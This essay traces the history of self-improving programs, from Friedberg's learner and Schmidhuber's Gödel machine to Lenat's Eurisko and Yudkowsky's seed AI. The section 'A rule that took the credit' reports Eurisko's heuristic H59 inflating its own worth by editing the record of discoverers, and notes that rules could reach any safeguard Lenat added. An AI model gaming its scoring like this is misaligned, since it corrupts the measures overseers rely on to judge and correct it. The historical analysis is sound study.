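Ten years before Waterman's dissertation, R. M. Friedberg tried to get a machine to write its own instructions. He was a second-year medical student, and The Harvard Crimson reported that he ran his tests over the summer on an IBM 704 in Poughkeepsie. He used it to simulate a simple imaginary computer called Herman, along with a "teacher" and a "learner". He argued that to get a machine to do a job such as translation, people must either reduce the job to an exact science, so that they can give the machine precise instructions, or build a machine that doesn't need them.

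The learner started with a random program of 64 instructions. The task might be to check whether two binary digits were both 1 and store the answer in a particular place. The only feedback after each attempt was whether the program had succeeded. Friedberg's idea was to try many programs and, for each place in memory, favour the instruction that had most often been there when a program worked.

He reported "limited success". Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that the machine had taken about a thousand times longer to solve some extremely simple problems than pure chance would have.

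Friedberg's learner did worse than random guessing partly because of what Minsky called the "mesa phenomenon". Someone walking uphill in fog can tell from each step whether they are getting higher. But changing one instruction in a program usually makes either no difference to the result or a large one, so the landscape is mostly flat ground with a few cliffs. Because Friedberg's learner changed its program a little at a time, it kept trying similar programs that didn't work. Guessing a completely new program each time would at least have produced more varied attempts.

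The other part is how the learner assigned credit. It scored each instruction separately, although an instruction's value depends on the rest of the program. An instruction that stores the answer is essential, for example, but it is useless until other instructions have computed the answer. Minsky thought that credit should go to groups of instructions that do a job together, such as subroutines. Samuel could score his features separately because mobility is useful whatever is happening in the centre of the board.

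In *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) made various changes to their machines, compared them with others that did not score instructions, and concluded that the scoring could help. Minsky disagreed, because the improved machine was still slightly worse than chance, and he thought the changes had helped only by making its search more random. He seems to have been right, since beating a bad version of the same machine is poor evidence of learning when random guessing beats both. Friedberg and his colleagues made their real progress by dividing a problem into parts and solving them in order, which did not involve the scoring.

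These results support Yudkowsky's later insistence on understanding, which he set against Leitl's proposal to improve AI by mutation and selection. The ability to change every instruction is of little use without some idea of what the instructions are for. But Friedberg's method of selection was especially crude. It gave no credit for partial success and did not protect useful groups of instructions. Later work on evolving programs dealt with some of these problems. Yampolskiy notes, for instance, that researchers may use highly modular programming languages so that every altered program at least runs.

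An optimising compiler changes program text in a more orderly way, rewriting a program so that it runs faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can rewrite itself. Yampolskiy suggests that it might become 20 per cent more efficient the first time and 3 per cent the second, and stop improving after a few more rounds. The compiler then runs faster, but it is no better at finding new ways to make programs fast. Yudkowsky's *Coding a Transhuman AI* has a section on "self-swallowing compilers", so in 1998 he was thinking about programs that process their own code. That idea isn't peculiar to any of the researchers discussed here.

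### Minsky's prediction of 1966

In an article for the September 1966 issue of Scientific American, five years after he criticised Friedberg, Minsky wrote that a program could not improve itself substantially without "at least a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving process" and some ability to recognise an improvement when it found one. He saw no reason in principle why a machine could not have both. He thought a machine with "a model of its own workings" could work on self-improvement as it worked on any other problem. The magazine's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints the passage.

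Minsky thought that the programs of 1966 were "not quite smart enough" to improve themselves, and could improve only much simpler programs. But he predicted that once people have devised programs with a real capacity for self-improvement, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin".

The reprint leaves out two sentences that Yampolskiy quotes. In them Minsky predicted that as the machine improved both itself and its model of itself, people would begin to see everything they associate with words like "consciousness" and "intuition". He wrote that it was hard to say how close "this threshold" was, but that once it was crossed, "the world will not be the same".

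Minsky's idea is closer to seed AI than anything in Good's 1965 paper. He joined two of the claims that Yudkowsky later combined, that a program improves itself by understanding how it works and that the improvement becomes rapid past some threshold. Good wanted people to teach his machine how it was built, and the machine had to be a better designer than any human. Minsky required only a rudimentary understanding, so his process could begin below human level, although he did not say so.

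His argument for rapid progress is very thin, though. He put the threshold at the point where a program has a genuine capacity for self-improvement, but did not say how large the improvements would be or whether each would make the next one easier. A program could understand itself well enough to find a few improvements and then find no more. Yudkowsky's Transcend Point is a better place for the threshold because it accounts for the size of each gain.

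Minsky apparently became bolder after his 1966 article, which gave no dates. The journalist Darrach (1970) quoted him as expecting, in three to eight years, a machine that would educate itself "with fantastic speed". A reporter's account of a conversation is weaker evidence of what Minsky believed than an article he wrote himself.

The 1966 article is plainly a predecessor of seed AI, but the evidence that it was a source is weak. Although Yudkowsky also wrote in 1999 that a seed AI needs a model of itself, almost anyone describing such a program would use those words. The idea also spread well beyond the magazine, so Yudkowsky could have met it without seeing the article. For example, *Human Enhancement Beyond the Machine Age*, an essay for designers, quoted Minsky's sentence about a rapid evolutionary process and urged readers to take it seriously.

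### Changing the way of learning

Good had defined "learning of type II" but had no method for it. The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber took up this problem in his 1987 diploma thesis on learning how to learn. He proposed to improve programs through mutation and selection, then to apply the same process to the programs that did the mutating and selecting, and to repeat this at higher levels. Leitl's mutation functions were a similar idea.

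A new way of learning is much harder to judge than a new weight in a checkers formula. Its value shows only after the program has used it to learn something, and by then other things may have changed too. Having several levels of learning makes this worse, since each level has to wait for results from the one below. The levels also have to stop somewhere, so nothing improves the top one.

In the 1990s Schmidhuber and his colleagues replaced the separate levels with what they called a *self-modifying policy*, a set of probabilities that determines which instruction the program carries out next. Some instructions act on the outside world, for example by moving a simulated robot through a maze, and others alter the probabilities. The same probabilities also govern how often and in what way the program makes these alterations, so by altering them the program can change how it will modify itself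 in future.

Most such changes would do harm, so the program needs a way to get rid of them. Schmidhuber's test keeps a change only if reward has come in faster since the change than it did before. Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let v₁, v₂ and so on be the times of the changes that are still in force. The program keeps them all only if

R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(v₁)]/(t − v₁) < [R(t) − R(v₂)]/(t − v₂) < …

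Each expression is the average rate of reward from the beginning, or from one of the changes, up to the present. The inequalities mean that the average must be higher the later the program starts counting. If the inequalities don't all hold, the program undoes the latest change and tests the remaining changes again, until the inequalities hold or no changes are left.

For example, suppose a program earns 10 units of reward in its first 100 steps and then makes change A. By step 200 its total is 25. It has earned 0.15 per step since A, compared with 0.125 over the whole run, so it keeps A. It then makes change B, and by step 300 its total is 38. It has earned 0.13 per step since B, which is better than the average of about 0.127 over the whole run but worse than the average of 0.14 since A. The program therefore undoes B and keeps A.

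The test counts time spent on learning like any other time, so a change that makes the program ponder for longer must bring enough extra reward to make up for the delay. The average reward since an early change also includes the effects of later changes. An early change that brings little reward itself but makes the program better at finding useful changes therefore eventually gets credit for doing so. Samuel's delta could not provide this credit, because it covered only a few moves ahead and did not measure whether the program's way of learning was a good one.

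Still, a bad change can pass the test by coincidence if the tasks happen to get easier just after it. Reward will then speed up, and the program will keep the change, at least until a later test. Passing also doesn't mean that progress is explosive, because the rate of reward could keep rising by ever smaller amounts, like the gains in Chalmers's example. So Schmidhuber's policies are a strong precedent for the claim that a program can change the rules by which it changes itself, but they don't particularly support the claim that gains compound. They also don't involve understanding, because a program can keep a change that works without any account of why it works.

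The program could not change the test, which served as a small version of Turing's constitution. In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed a design that could in principle rewrite even that part. He named it the *Gödel machine*, after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how to express statements about a formal system within the system itself. The machine starts with a formal description of its hardware, its software, its goal and the available information about its environment. Alongside its ordinary work, it searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would serve the goal better than keeping its current software and looking for another rewrite. When it finds such a proof, it carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the part that searches for proofs.

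The Gödel machine has to prove that making a rewrite now is better than continuing to search for another. A machine that accepted any improvement might adopt a small one and lose the chance of a much better one.

LessWrong's entry on seed AI says that a Gödel machine "rigorously defines a specification" for a seed AI. This fits parts of Yudkowsky's picture, since the machine has a complete description of its own code and none of its software is permanently protected from change. But the specification covers when to accept a rewrite and gives little guidance on how to think of a good one. Yudkowsky expected his AI to find improvements as a programmer does, by knowing what each piece of code is for, whereas a Gödel machine could go through possible proofs one after another. It may also run its original program forever, if it cannot find a proof for any useful rewrite in the time available.

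Yampolskiy describes Gödel machines as variants of brute-force search and considers the general method infeasible in practice. He puts Schmidhuber's earlier self-improving programs in the same group, which is unfair to the self-modifying policies, since they ran on the computers of the 1990s and learned small tasks. They needed only evidence from experience that a change helped, while the Gödel machine needs proof. Programmers rarely have proof that a change to a complicated program will make it more useful, and they would get little done if they waited for it. According to Yampolskiy, Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson drew the same conclusion and insisted that self-programming has to proceed by experiment. The later Darwin Gödel Machine tests its rewrites instead of proving that they will help.

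## Eurisko, a program that revised its own heuristics

Douglas Lenat started work on Eurisko at Stanford in 1976. Unlike Waterman's poker program, it could revise the instructions it used to repair its rules. Lenat chose this design because his previous program had produced brilliant results at first and then stopped producing new ones.

### A mathematician that ran dry

The previous program was AM, the Automated Mathematician, which Lenat wrote for his doctorate. An earlier program of his could only reproduce another researcher's well-known work. He blamed this on having given it such a specific target, so he gave AM none. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a profile based on interviews with Lenat, reports that AM started with 115 concepts from set theory (the mathematics of collections) and several hundred heuristics for exploring them.

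*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) explains how AM got from sets to numbers. AM had a procedure for testing whether two sets are equal. The procedure takes an element from the first set, checks that the second set has it too, removes it from both, and starts again. If both sets run out together, they are equal. Two random sets hardly ever pass this test, and one of AM's heuristics was to generalize any test that rarely succeeds. AM dropped the check, so that the procedure removed one element from each set until one of them was empty. The new test succeeds whenever the two sets are the same size, and this led AM to the idea of number. Later, a heuristic for looking at extreme cases led it to numbers with exactly two divisors, the primes.

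After its first 200 or so discoveries, AM started to do silly things, such as defining numbers that are both odd and even. According to Johnson, the proportion of good concepts fell from 62.5 per cent to less than 10 per cent.

Lenat's explanation was that AM had heuristics for sets but was now working on arithmetic. A person who moves into a new field picks up rules of thumb for it, but AM couldn't. In *Overview of EURISKO* (1981), an unpublished draft, Greiner, one of Lenat's collaborators, similarly complained that AM had to reason about numbers in the language of sets.

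To test the explanation, Lenat wrote some new heuristics for AM by hand, and the proportion of good concepts rose slightly. This was weak evidence for the explanation. The rise may have been small because he wrote the wrong heuristics, or because a lack of heuristics was not the main problem. But Lenat was convinced, and he decided that the next program should find its own heuristics.

### Rules in the same form as everything else

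*EURISKO*, Lenat's companion paper of 1983, described how the new program worked. Eurisko keeps its knowledge in *units*, which are records with named slots. For instance, in the war game that made the program famous, the unit for an energy gun has one slot for the categories it belongs to and another that points to a separate unit on how well it hits.

Units also have a *worth* between 0 and 1000. The energy gun has two. The first measures how useful the gun is on a ship, and it fell from 500 to 100 as simulated battles showed that enough armour makes a ship invulnerable to it. The second measures how useful the unit has been to the program, and it fell from 500 to 400 after Eurisko spent time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons without finding much.

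A heuristic is also a unit. Its slots hold the conditions under which it applies, the actions it takes, and records of how long it runs and how often it succeeds. Because the program treats both multiplication and heuristics as operations, a heuristic such as "if an operation has been useful many times, try to generalise it" can apply to multiplication, to another heuristic, or to itself. Lenat therefore needed no separate machinery for meta-heuristics.

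The program runs in three nested loops:

1. The outer loop chooses a topic, such as number theory or games, and stays with it for minutes or, rarely, days of computer time.
2. The middle loop chooses a task from the topic's *agenda*, a list of things to do in order of priority. A typical task is to find some examples of prime numbers that read the same backwards.
3. The inner loop chooses heuristics that bear on the task and runs them.

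Each topic has its own agenda because Lenat thought that research advances in bursts. A field often seems to stagnate just before someone finds something, so a program that abandoned a topic whenever progress slowed would make only superficial discoveries.

Every task also comes with reasons for doing it. Before starting the task at the top of the agenda, the program checks whether those reasons still hold and lowers the task's priority if they don't. If the task now ranks below the second one, the program puts it back in the list and checks the new top task. It doesn't need to recheck the whole list, because priorities almost never go up at this stage. After each task, the program reviews what happened. It usually puts a failed task back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might help it succeed next time.

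Lenat took about six years to get this arrangement right. At first he gave each heuristic just two main slots, IF and THEN, each containing a large chunk of Lisp code, sometimes more than a page long. When the program applied its heuristics to one another, the results were terrible. Friedberg had run into much the same trouble in the 1950s.

AM had avoided this by luck. In Lisp, the definition of a simple mathematical concept is only a line or two long, and changing a word in it often defines another sensible concept. AM's test for a set of sets, for example, checked that something was a set whose elements were all sets. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives a test for a list of lists. Lenat concluded that AM had really been exploring small Lisp programs and that its success now looked "much more like a fluke".

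He fixed this by cutting heuristics into smaller pieces. He noticed, for instance, that many ended by printing something, so he made a slot for final printing and moved that code into it. He did the same for other kinds of test and action until IF and THEN had disappeared. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the same crude operations began to produce useful heuristics.

The program started to improve its rules only after a person had spent years finding a form in which they were easy to improve. Lenat wanted Eurisko to find better forms itself, and it sometimes did. When the slot for the parts of a computer chip became overloaded with hundreds of entries, one heuristic proposed splitting it, and others divided it sensibly into separate slots for gates, wires and so on.

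### One heuristic through the whole cycle

Lenat followed one heuristic, labelled H12, from beginning to end. Like other heuristics, H12 had a quick test for whether it might be relevant and a slower one for whether it really was. The quick test consisted of several conditions joined by AND.

H12 had succeeded many times, so another heuristic added a task to the agenda to look for generalisations of it. When the middle loop selected that task, the inner loop collected heuristics for generalising, and one of them replaced the AND in H12's quick test with OR. Eurisko now had a second version, H12′, whose quick test required only one of the conditions to be met.

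It then tried the new version, H12′, which passed the quick test much more often, as one would expect. But H12′ passed the slower test no more often than before, and the quick test took just as long. The change had added work without producing more results, so the program deleted H12′.

Eurisko then wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented H12′ from surviving. One was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Another was never to generalise a heuristic's quick test, and a third was never to change the main connective in any slot. All of them fit the single case of H12, but most were bound to be too sweeping, so Eurisko gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded how well it worked. It eventually kept the first and a variant of the second permanently.

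This is a clear example of a program changing the way it changes its rules, though the improvement was very modest. Banning one bad kind of edit saves some time in future, but it doesn't help the program find good edits.

Eurisko specialised rules as well as generalising them. One rule, R26, looked for a certain kind of imbalance in a concept and defined a new concept without that imbalance. R26 tended to create a rapidly growing amount of slow work. When Eurisko ran R26 on R26, it produced a version that applied only when there was plenty of computer time. The new version did better, and Eurisko eventually archived the original after its worth fell.

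Another rule, R22, wrote new rules from a template. Given any kind of thing with two slots that could hold the same type of value, it produced a heuristic that recommended studying the case where the two values are equal. For functions with two inputs, this means giving both inputs the same number, which turns addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. Lenat called the resulting heuristic one of the most useful, but Eurisko was rediscovering it. Lenat had worked it out years earlier, and AM had already had it.

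### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko became famous for its performance in Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in the science-fiction series Traveller. Each player has a trillion credits to design a fleet of up to 100 spaceships. A ship has about fifty parameters, such as armour thickness and how much fuel it carries, and the rules take up more than a hundred pages. Battles are tactically simple, so the better fleet usually wins.

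Lenat had never played the game or seen anyone play it. He added 146 units to Eurisko by hand to describe the rules and equipment. The two units he printed in full are dated 4 June 1981, a month before the national tournament in San Mateo, California. He also gave Eurisko a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships, each carrying one enormous gun. The game's designers had calculated that about twenty such ships made the best possible fleet, and most players agreed.

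Eurisko then simulated battles between two fleets, which lasted between two and thirty minutes each. After each battle it listed the differences between the winner and the loser, and derived many possible design rules that would have favoured the winner. It checked these rules against earlier battles. If several survived, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and made them fight. At first it changed its fleets at random, but rules such as "more armour is better" and "smaller ships are better" soon guided the changes. Johnson puts the total at about 10,000 battles.

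The final fleet had 96 ships. Seventy-five were slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons and no big gun. They were nearly as clumsy as the rules allowed. This followed from the most general heuristic Eurisko had found for the game, which was to choose a value near the extreme but not at it.

In one simulated battle, the losing side's only survivor was a lifeboat so small and agile that nothing could hit it, so Eurisko added a similar ship to the fleet. It then looked for a way to destroy such a ship, in case an opponent had one, and designed a slow, unarmoured ship whose single weapon was useless against normal ships but very easy to aim.

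In a typical tournament battle, the first exchange of fire cost Eurisko about 15 ships, or 16 per cent of its fleet, and its opponent about 5, or 25 per cent. After two exchanges Eurisko had 70 ships left and its opponent had 11. After four they had 46 and 1, and the fifth finished the battle. Eurisko's second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot. In the final, Lenat explained to his opponent that if Eurisko began to lose, it could leave only the unhittable ship at the front, repair all the others and start again, as often as necessary. The opponent surrendered after doing the calculations.

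Many of the fleet's strengths came from loopholes in the rules. A hit on the crew, for example, reduced its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. Lenat admitted that these designs might be of little use to a real navy. He thought Eurisko had even benefited from its lack of common sense, because human players modeled their ships on real warships, while Eurisko had no knowledge of what a warship should look like.

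The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and banned repairs. Eurisko won again with a fleet that was nearly the opposite of the first, made up mostly of very fast ships with no armour. It also exploited a new loophole. A damaged ship slowed the whole fleet, so one of its ships would fire on itself and sink if damaged. According to Johnson, the organisers then told Lenat that they would discontinue the tournaments if Eurisko entered and won in 1983, and he withdrew.

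### Chips, mathematics and its own code

Lenat's other successful application of Eurisko was designing three-dimensional computer chips. The program combined regions of metal and semiconductor, worked out what the resulting device would do, and evaluated whether that was useful. It quickly rediscovered some standard components, including a common type of transistor. Lenat attributed this to the language he had given it for describing devices, in which those components were short expressions. About one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting, and the search took roughly ten times as much computing as designing the fleets.

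The best find was a small device with two inputs that performs two logical operations at once. One part conducts if at least one input is on (OR), and another if at least one is off (NAND). Copies fit together in three dimensions, and the device became the basic building block of Lenat's chip designs.

Eurisko also found a remarkably small memory cell because of a bug that it had introduced itself. It had simplified a test by dropping the conditions that checked for the edge of the grid, so cells on the right edge now had cells on the left edge as neighbours. Lenat worked out that the design would function in reality if it were built on a Möbius strip, a band with a half twist in it.

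Lenat also connected one of Eurisko's heuristics with an inverter, a simple component, which he called the first chip of this type that anyone had successfully made. He cites a 1980 paper by James Gibbons, the Stanford engineer who advised him on chips, and K. F. Lee. But in 1983 Lenat described chip design as the most recent of Eurisko's tasks, so Gibbons and Lee may well have made the inverter before the program did any work on chips.

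The results in mathematics were poorer. Eurisko started with about 200 concepts, and in 500 hours it examined another thousand and rated 200 of them interesting. These included eleven new heuristics, or one for every 45 hours of computing, and seven new types of slot. One of the better heuristics was to look for a fast way of computing the inverse of a function before using it even once. Lenat was sad to report that Eurisko had found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory.

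Eurisko's work on its own code is the most relevant to seed AI. Lenat wrote units for about 200 common Lisp functions and for about half of Eurisko's own functions, so the program had a partial description of itself. Of the Lisp functions, EQUAL tests whether two things have the same contents, while EQ does a faster check for whether they are the same object in memory. Eurisko worked out that EQ is a stricter version of EQUAL and began replacing one with the other in its own code. Most of the replacements were useless or caused errors, but occasionally one improved the code. Eurisko also tried running EQ before EQUAL, which was faster. The extra check shouldn't have made a difference, and the speedup exposed a bug in the version of Lisp Lenat was using.

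The program did best with functions that Lenat had already divided into units. Each slot in a unit held a short piece of code with a known type and purpose, so a change to it usually made sense, whereas a change to a long stretch of ordinary code almost never did.

The three loops that ran the program were also stored in units. Lenat had put them there so that Eurisko could improve its own control code, but he reported that its attempts had "always resulted in bugs". He attributed this to its poor grasp of programming and learning, among other things. Keeping the loops in units did help the program explain what it was doing and detect when it might be stuck.

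### A rule that took the credit

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, rose almost immediately to a worth of 999. Lenat was excited, but when he read it, he couldn't see what made it so good. He monitored it and found that whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

H59's cheating was unintentional. Eurisko raised the worth of any rule recorded as a discoverer, so a rule could earn this reward by making discoveries or, much more easily, by editing the record. A process that produces many variants and keeps the highest-scoring ones will eventually find a rule that edits the record, if the variants can change how the program keeps score.

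Lenat found this type of problem very hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually made a small core of code that the rest of the program could not modify. Samuel had fixed his checkers program's goal from the start, whereas Lenat had let Eurisko change more of itself and had to restrict it later.

On another occasion, during what Lenat called an ill-advised experiment, Eurisko produced a heuristic that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. That heuristic was one of the first to be deleted, which solved the problem.

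### How much the program did

The tournament victories are good evidence that the fleets were strong. Human players did their best to beat them and failed, and a Traveller magazine published the winning design. The victories are much weaker evidence that Eurisko won because it could revise its heuristics.

Lenat wrote that the credit for the win should be "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko", and that neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them. But about every twelve hours of machine time, usually in the morning after an overnight run, he went through the results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. The fleet work had taken 1,300 hours by the time he wrote, which suggests he did this about a hundred times. Lenat therefore helped select Eurisko's rules, and his 60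 per cent seems honest. Nobody can check the exact split, because he did not publish a comparison with runs in which he did not intervene.

A simpler program might also have won by starting with a reasonable fleet, making small changes and keeping those that won. Lenat pointed out that there were far too many possible fleets to search systematically or at random, but this method does neither. It would find trends such as smaller ships, more ships and thicker armour without any heuristics about heuristics. The task was also easier because nearly all the other players brought the same type of fleet, so a design that reliably beat twenty huge ships with big guns would beat almost all of them.

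The second victory is better evidence for the heuristics. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers announced the final rules only a week or so before the 1982 tournament. That would have been too little time for Eurisko to find a winning fleet from scratch, as it had in the first year. But most of its general rules about the game still applied, and the rule about nearly extreme values quickly led to a ship with almost no defence, which made the finalist resign. One would hope to see this if the program had learned something general, but Lenat had also had a year to learn about the game.

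Lenat did compare Eurisko with and without heuristics in a simulation of biological evolution. The program learned to make changes that go together, such as giving an animal thicker and whiter fur at the same time. He reported that the simulated animals improved quickly with these heuristics and hardly at all with random mutation. He gave no figures in the 1983 paper, but this was at least the right kind of comparison.

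It is also unclear how much Eurisko changed itself. Greiner wrote in his draft, which predates the first tournament, that users were still making almost all the significant changes to the program, though he expected Eurisko to start improving itself soon. Two years later, Lenat could point to real examples of self-revision, such as H12 and R26, but he chose them himself and called his evidence anecdotal.

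### Three diagnoses

The first important criticism was of AM. In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that its techniques remained obscure despite its impressive performance, and that Lenat's description of the program was a poor guide to what it did. More broadly, they objected that AI researchers often built large, striking programs without stating clearly what theory the programs supported, which left other researchers with little to build on.

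Lenat and John Seely Brown replied the same year in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*. They argued, as Lenat had in 1983, that AM succeeded because Lisp happens to suit mathematics so well, and they stressed the importance of choosing the right way to represent knowledge. *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko*, a later guide to the literature, attributes some of the criticism to misunderstandings, because Lenat's thesis had described AM in pseudocode, an informal mixture of English and programming. That is a fair defence of AM, but it also supports Ritchie and Hanna, because a doctoral thesis should explain a program clearly enough for careful readers to tell how it works.

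The reply also shows how much Lenat's opinion had changed. In 1976 he thought AM had faltered because it couldn't find new heuristics. By 1983 he thought a suitable representation mattered even more, and that the lack of heuristics looks like the main problem only once the representation is right. He soon added a third explanation, that his programs didn't know enough.

The 1983 papers contain hints of this. Eurisko tried to model its users so that it could, for example, be more deferential to mathematicians. It learned very little about them, which didn't surprise Lenat, because the program had started with no deep knowledge of psychology. Lenat also remarked that people can draw on a rich store of metaphor when they name a new idea, while it is hard for a program to come up with a better name than something like "G0001".

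In 1984 he began Cyc, a project to write down by hand the knowledge that people take for granted, and he spent the rest of his career on it. According to LessWrong's entry on Eurisko, Cyc's original purpose was to supply Eurisko with general knowledge.

This third diagnosis is plausible, but Eurisko's record doesn't clearly support it. The program did best in a game where, by Lenat's own account, a lack of common sense was an advantage. It did worst in elementary mathematics, where common sense is of little use and where he suspected that earlier mathematicians had left nothing easy to find. When it tried to rewrite its control code, it lacked programming skill, which everyday facts about the world would not have provided. The 1983 papers contain no experiment in which Lenat gave Eurisko more general knowledge and measured whether it did better.

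Few people took up the work after Lenat left it. *lets reimplement eurisko*, a post on LessWrong, reports finding essentially no later research, but also no one arguing that Eurisko was a dead end. One likely reason so few people continued the work is that Lenat never released the program, so nobody else could run or improve it.

### The recovered code

When people asked Lenat in later years for the source code of AM and Eurisko, he said he hadn't kept any copies. He died in August 2023. That November, a programmer looking at Lenat's thesis noticed a passage that listed the files of AM and invited readers to "steal" them. White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, recounts searching for the file names and finding them in SAILDART, a public archive of the Stanford AI laboratory's computers. Eurisko was there too, along with some files related to Traveller. Nobody had come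 across them before because a password had protected all of Lenat's files until his death.

The AM files date from around 1977. Lenat ran the program on a computer with 256,000 words of memory, and the Lisp system took up more than half of that. One of the main files is much newer than the rest. In *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, white-flame warns that anyone who wants a working program may need an older version of that file.

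Eurisko proved easier to revive. Lenat wrote it in Interlisp, a dialect that hardly anyone uses now, but volunteers have been restoring Interlisp's final release, Medley, to run on modern computers (Young, Masinter and colleagues, 2025, *The Medley Interlisp Project*). According to White_Flame, another programmer had run Eurisko in Medley "with almost no changes" by early 2024. *EURISKO*, by seveno4, gives instructions for compiling and starting this version and for setting how much it prints about its work, on a scale from 0 to 100.

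The code runs, which answers a long-standing doubt, since for forty years outsiders had little more than Lenat's word that there was a working program behind the papers. But this doesn't confirm his results, because the instructions include no list of discoveries, and a program can start up and print messages without finding anything interesting. The archive may also lack the version Lenat used for the Traveller runs. He did those on Xerox 1100 machines, and these files come from Stanford's computers.

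The Traveller material would be the most useful for a proper test. In 2024, *eurisko lives*, a post on a forum for Traveller players, reported that the people working on the code had promised to release this material later. With the game's rules and the original starting fleet, someone could let Eurisko run for a thousand hours without deleting anything in the mornings, and compare its fleets with those of a simple program that only makes small changes and keeps the winners. The saved units could be informative even without a new run, because each has a slot that names its creator, either the person who typed it in or the heuristic that produced it. A complete set from July 1981 would therefore show which of the winning rules Eurisko had written, unless H59 had been adding its name to them.

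## From Eurisko to an AI that rewrites its own source code

Yudkowsky admired Eurisko for years before he could read Lenat's own account of it. In *EURISKO article obtained*, Yudkowsky (1999) told a mailing list on 7 December that he finally had "The Nature of Heuristics", the first of Lenat's papers on AM and Eurisko, which he had been looking for since he was about fourteen. He called Eurisko the "current record holder in seed AI", a position it had held since 1982, and wanted to know whether "secondhand accounts" had missed any fundamental ideas in its design.

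So when he criticised Eurisko fifteen months earlier in *Singularity Analysis*, he was relying on other people's descriptions. He may have read one in *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler's popular book on nanotechnology, which discusses Eurisko in its chapter on thinking machines. Yudkowsky wrote in *The Plan to Singularity* that he had lived with the prospect of nanotechnology since he was eleven, and that he hoped to be "the Drexler of transhuman AI".

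On 8 December Yudkowsky said that he did not have the 1983 article on Eurisko and that Lenat had not answered his email. In a later message, he said he had noticed that the package also contained both of Lenat's 1983 papers and Lenat and Brown's reply to their critics. He thought the papers might tell him so much that he would no longer need the source code. The archive dates the later message to 9 August, four months too early, because a processor upgrade had disrupted his computer's clock, as Yudkowsky explained in *Resend* (1999).

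Less than a month later Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity*, which survives in a revision of April 2001. He called Eurisko the best example of a seed AI "or, for that matter, of any AI", because it had done things no human had done in fields from games to chip design. He also called it the only attempt anyone had made at a true artificial mind, and said that other good programs, such as Marr's model of vision, had captured only one facet of thought. He found the lack of other attempts "oddly comforting", because it meant AI had no long history of failure at the real task.

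This is historically wrong. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote a program they named the General Problem Solver, and in the early 1980s Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom began Soar, which they intended as a general architecture for intelligence. Neither came close to a human mind, so there was a history of failure.

*The Plan* also shows its debt to Eurisko in a small, odd detail. Yudkowsky imagined AIs around the world exchanging heuristics, and his example was the rule that had worked so well for Eurisko in the Traveller tournaments, "Investigate cases close to extremes", in place of "Investigate extreme cases". He also concluded from Lenat's papers that the main talent needed to build a mind is the ability to "grit your teeth" and write every feature the program needs.

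### How well Eurisko fits the definition

Yudkowsky wrote his definition of seed AI in November 1999, a few weeks before he got the papers. It requires the AI to understand and rewrite its own code and architecture repeatedly. Eurisko meets parts of this definition.

Eurisko could rewrite its own code, and occasionally improved it. It could also use one change to guide the next, as it did after H12′ failed. But its mostly useless swaps of EQ and EQUAL showed that it understood very little of what it was rewriting.

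Eurisko did much worse at improving its architecture. It created a few new types of slot, which changed how it organised its knowledge, but it never managed to improve its own control loops. Lenat also kept stepping in to delete bad heuristics, so Eurisko did not carry on by itself until it reached the limits of its hardware.

In Yudkowsky's timetable, a program on Eurisko's level was a starting point. The first AI he planned to build, Chrystalyn, was to have "at least as much reflexivity as Eurisko", but he said it would lack the features needed to alter itself, learn new domains independently and adjust to changes in its architecture. Two more generations of software were to follow before Elisson, the actual seed AI. By this reckoning, his praise of Eurisko as the "best existing example" meant only that no other program was closer.

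### A sense for code

Yudkowsky thought an AI would need to perceive code to understand it. He based this on Marr's work on vision, which explains how a brain or a computer can get from points of light to solid objects through several intermediate descriptions. At Marr's "2½-D" stage, the system has worked out which way the visible surfaces face and how far away they are, but not yet what the objects are. When a reader asked in June 1999 whether he would give his AI a simulated space to live in, Yudkowsky replied that it was already native to code, a richer environment than any human had seen, and that he needed "2.5D code" rather than 2½-D vision.

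The codic cortex was to provide this. It was a *domdule*, a module for a single domain, and Yudkowsky gave such modules four jobs:

- *representing*, which means having data structures that mirror the things in the domain;
- *noticing*, or marking simple facts about them, such as similarities and causal links;
- *understanding*, which connects those facts to goals and purposes;
- *inventing*, or starting with a goal and producing a design that achieves it.

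Eurisko's trouble with EQ and EQUAL shows how noticing could help. If a program builds the list (1 2) in two places and compares the results, EQUAL returns true because the contents are the same, but EQ returns false because the lists are separate objects in memory. Eurisko could replace EQUAL with EQ and discover afterwards that something had broken. A codic cortex would have marked both lists as newly built, so the AI could have recognized in advance that EQ was wrong here and safe elsewhere.

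In 2002 Yudkowsky made perception a permanent part of his theory. He divided general intelligence into five levels of organisation, from lowest to highest: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Lenat had started at the level of concepts, giving Eurisko ready-made ones such as prime numbers and energy guns, but nothing resembling a sense.

Compilers already do some of this noticing. They build a structured representation of a program and detect, for instance, that it never uses a certain variable. But they have no information about what the program is for, so they get no further than the second of Yudkowsky's four jobs. He wrote much more about representing code and noticing things in it than about how a system could use those facts to understand the code's purpose, which is harder and is what Eurisko most needed.

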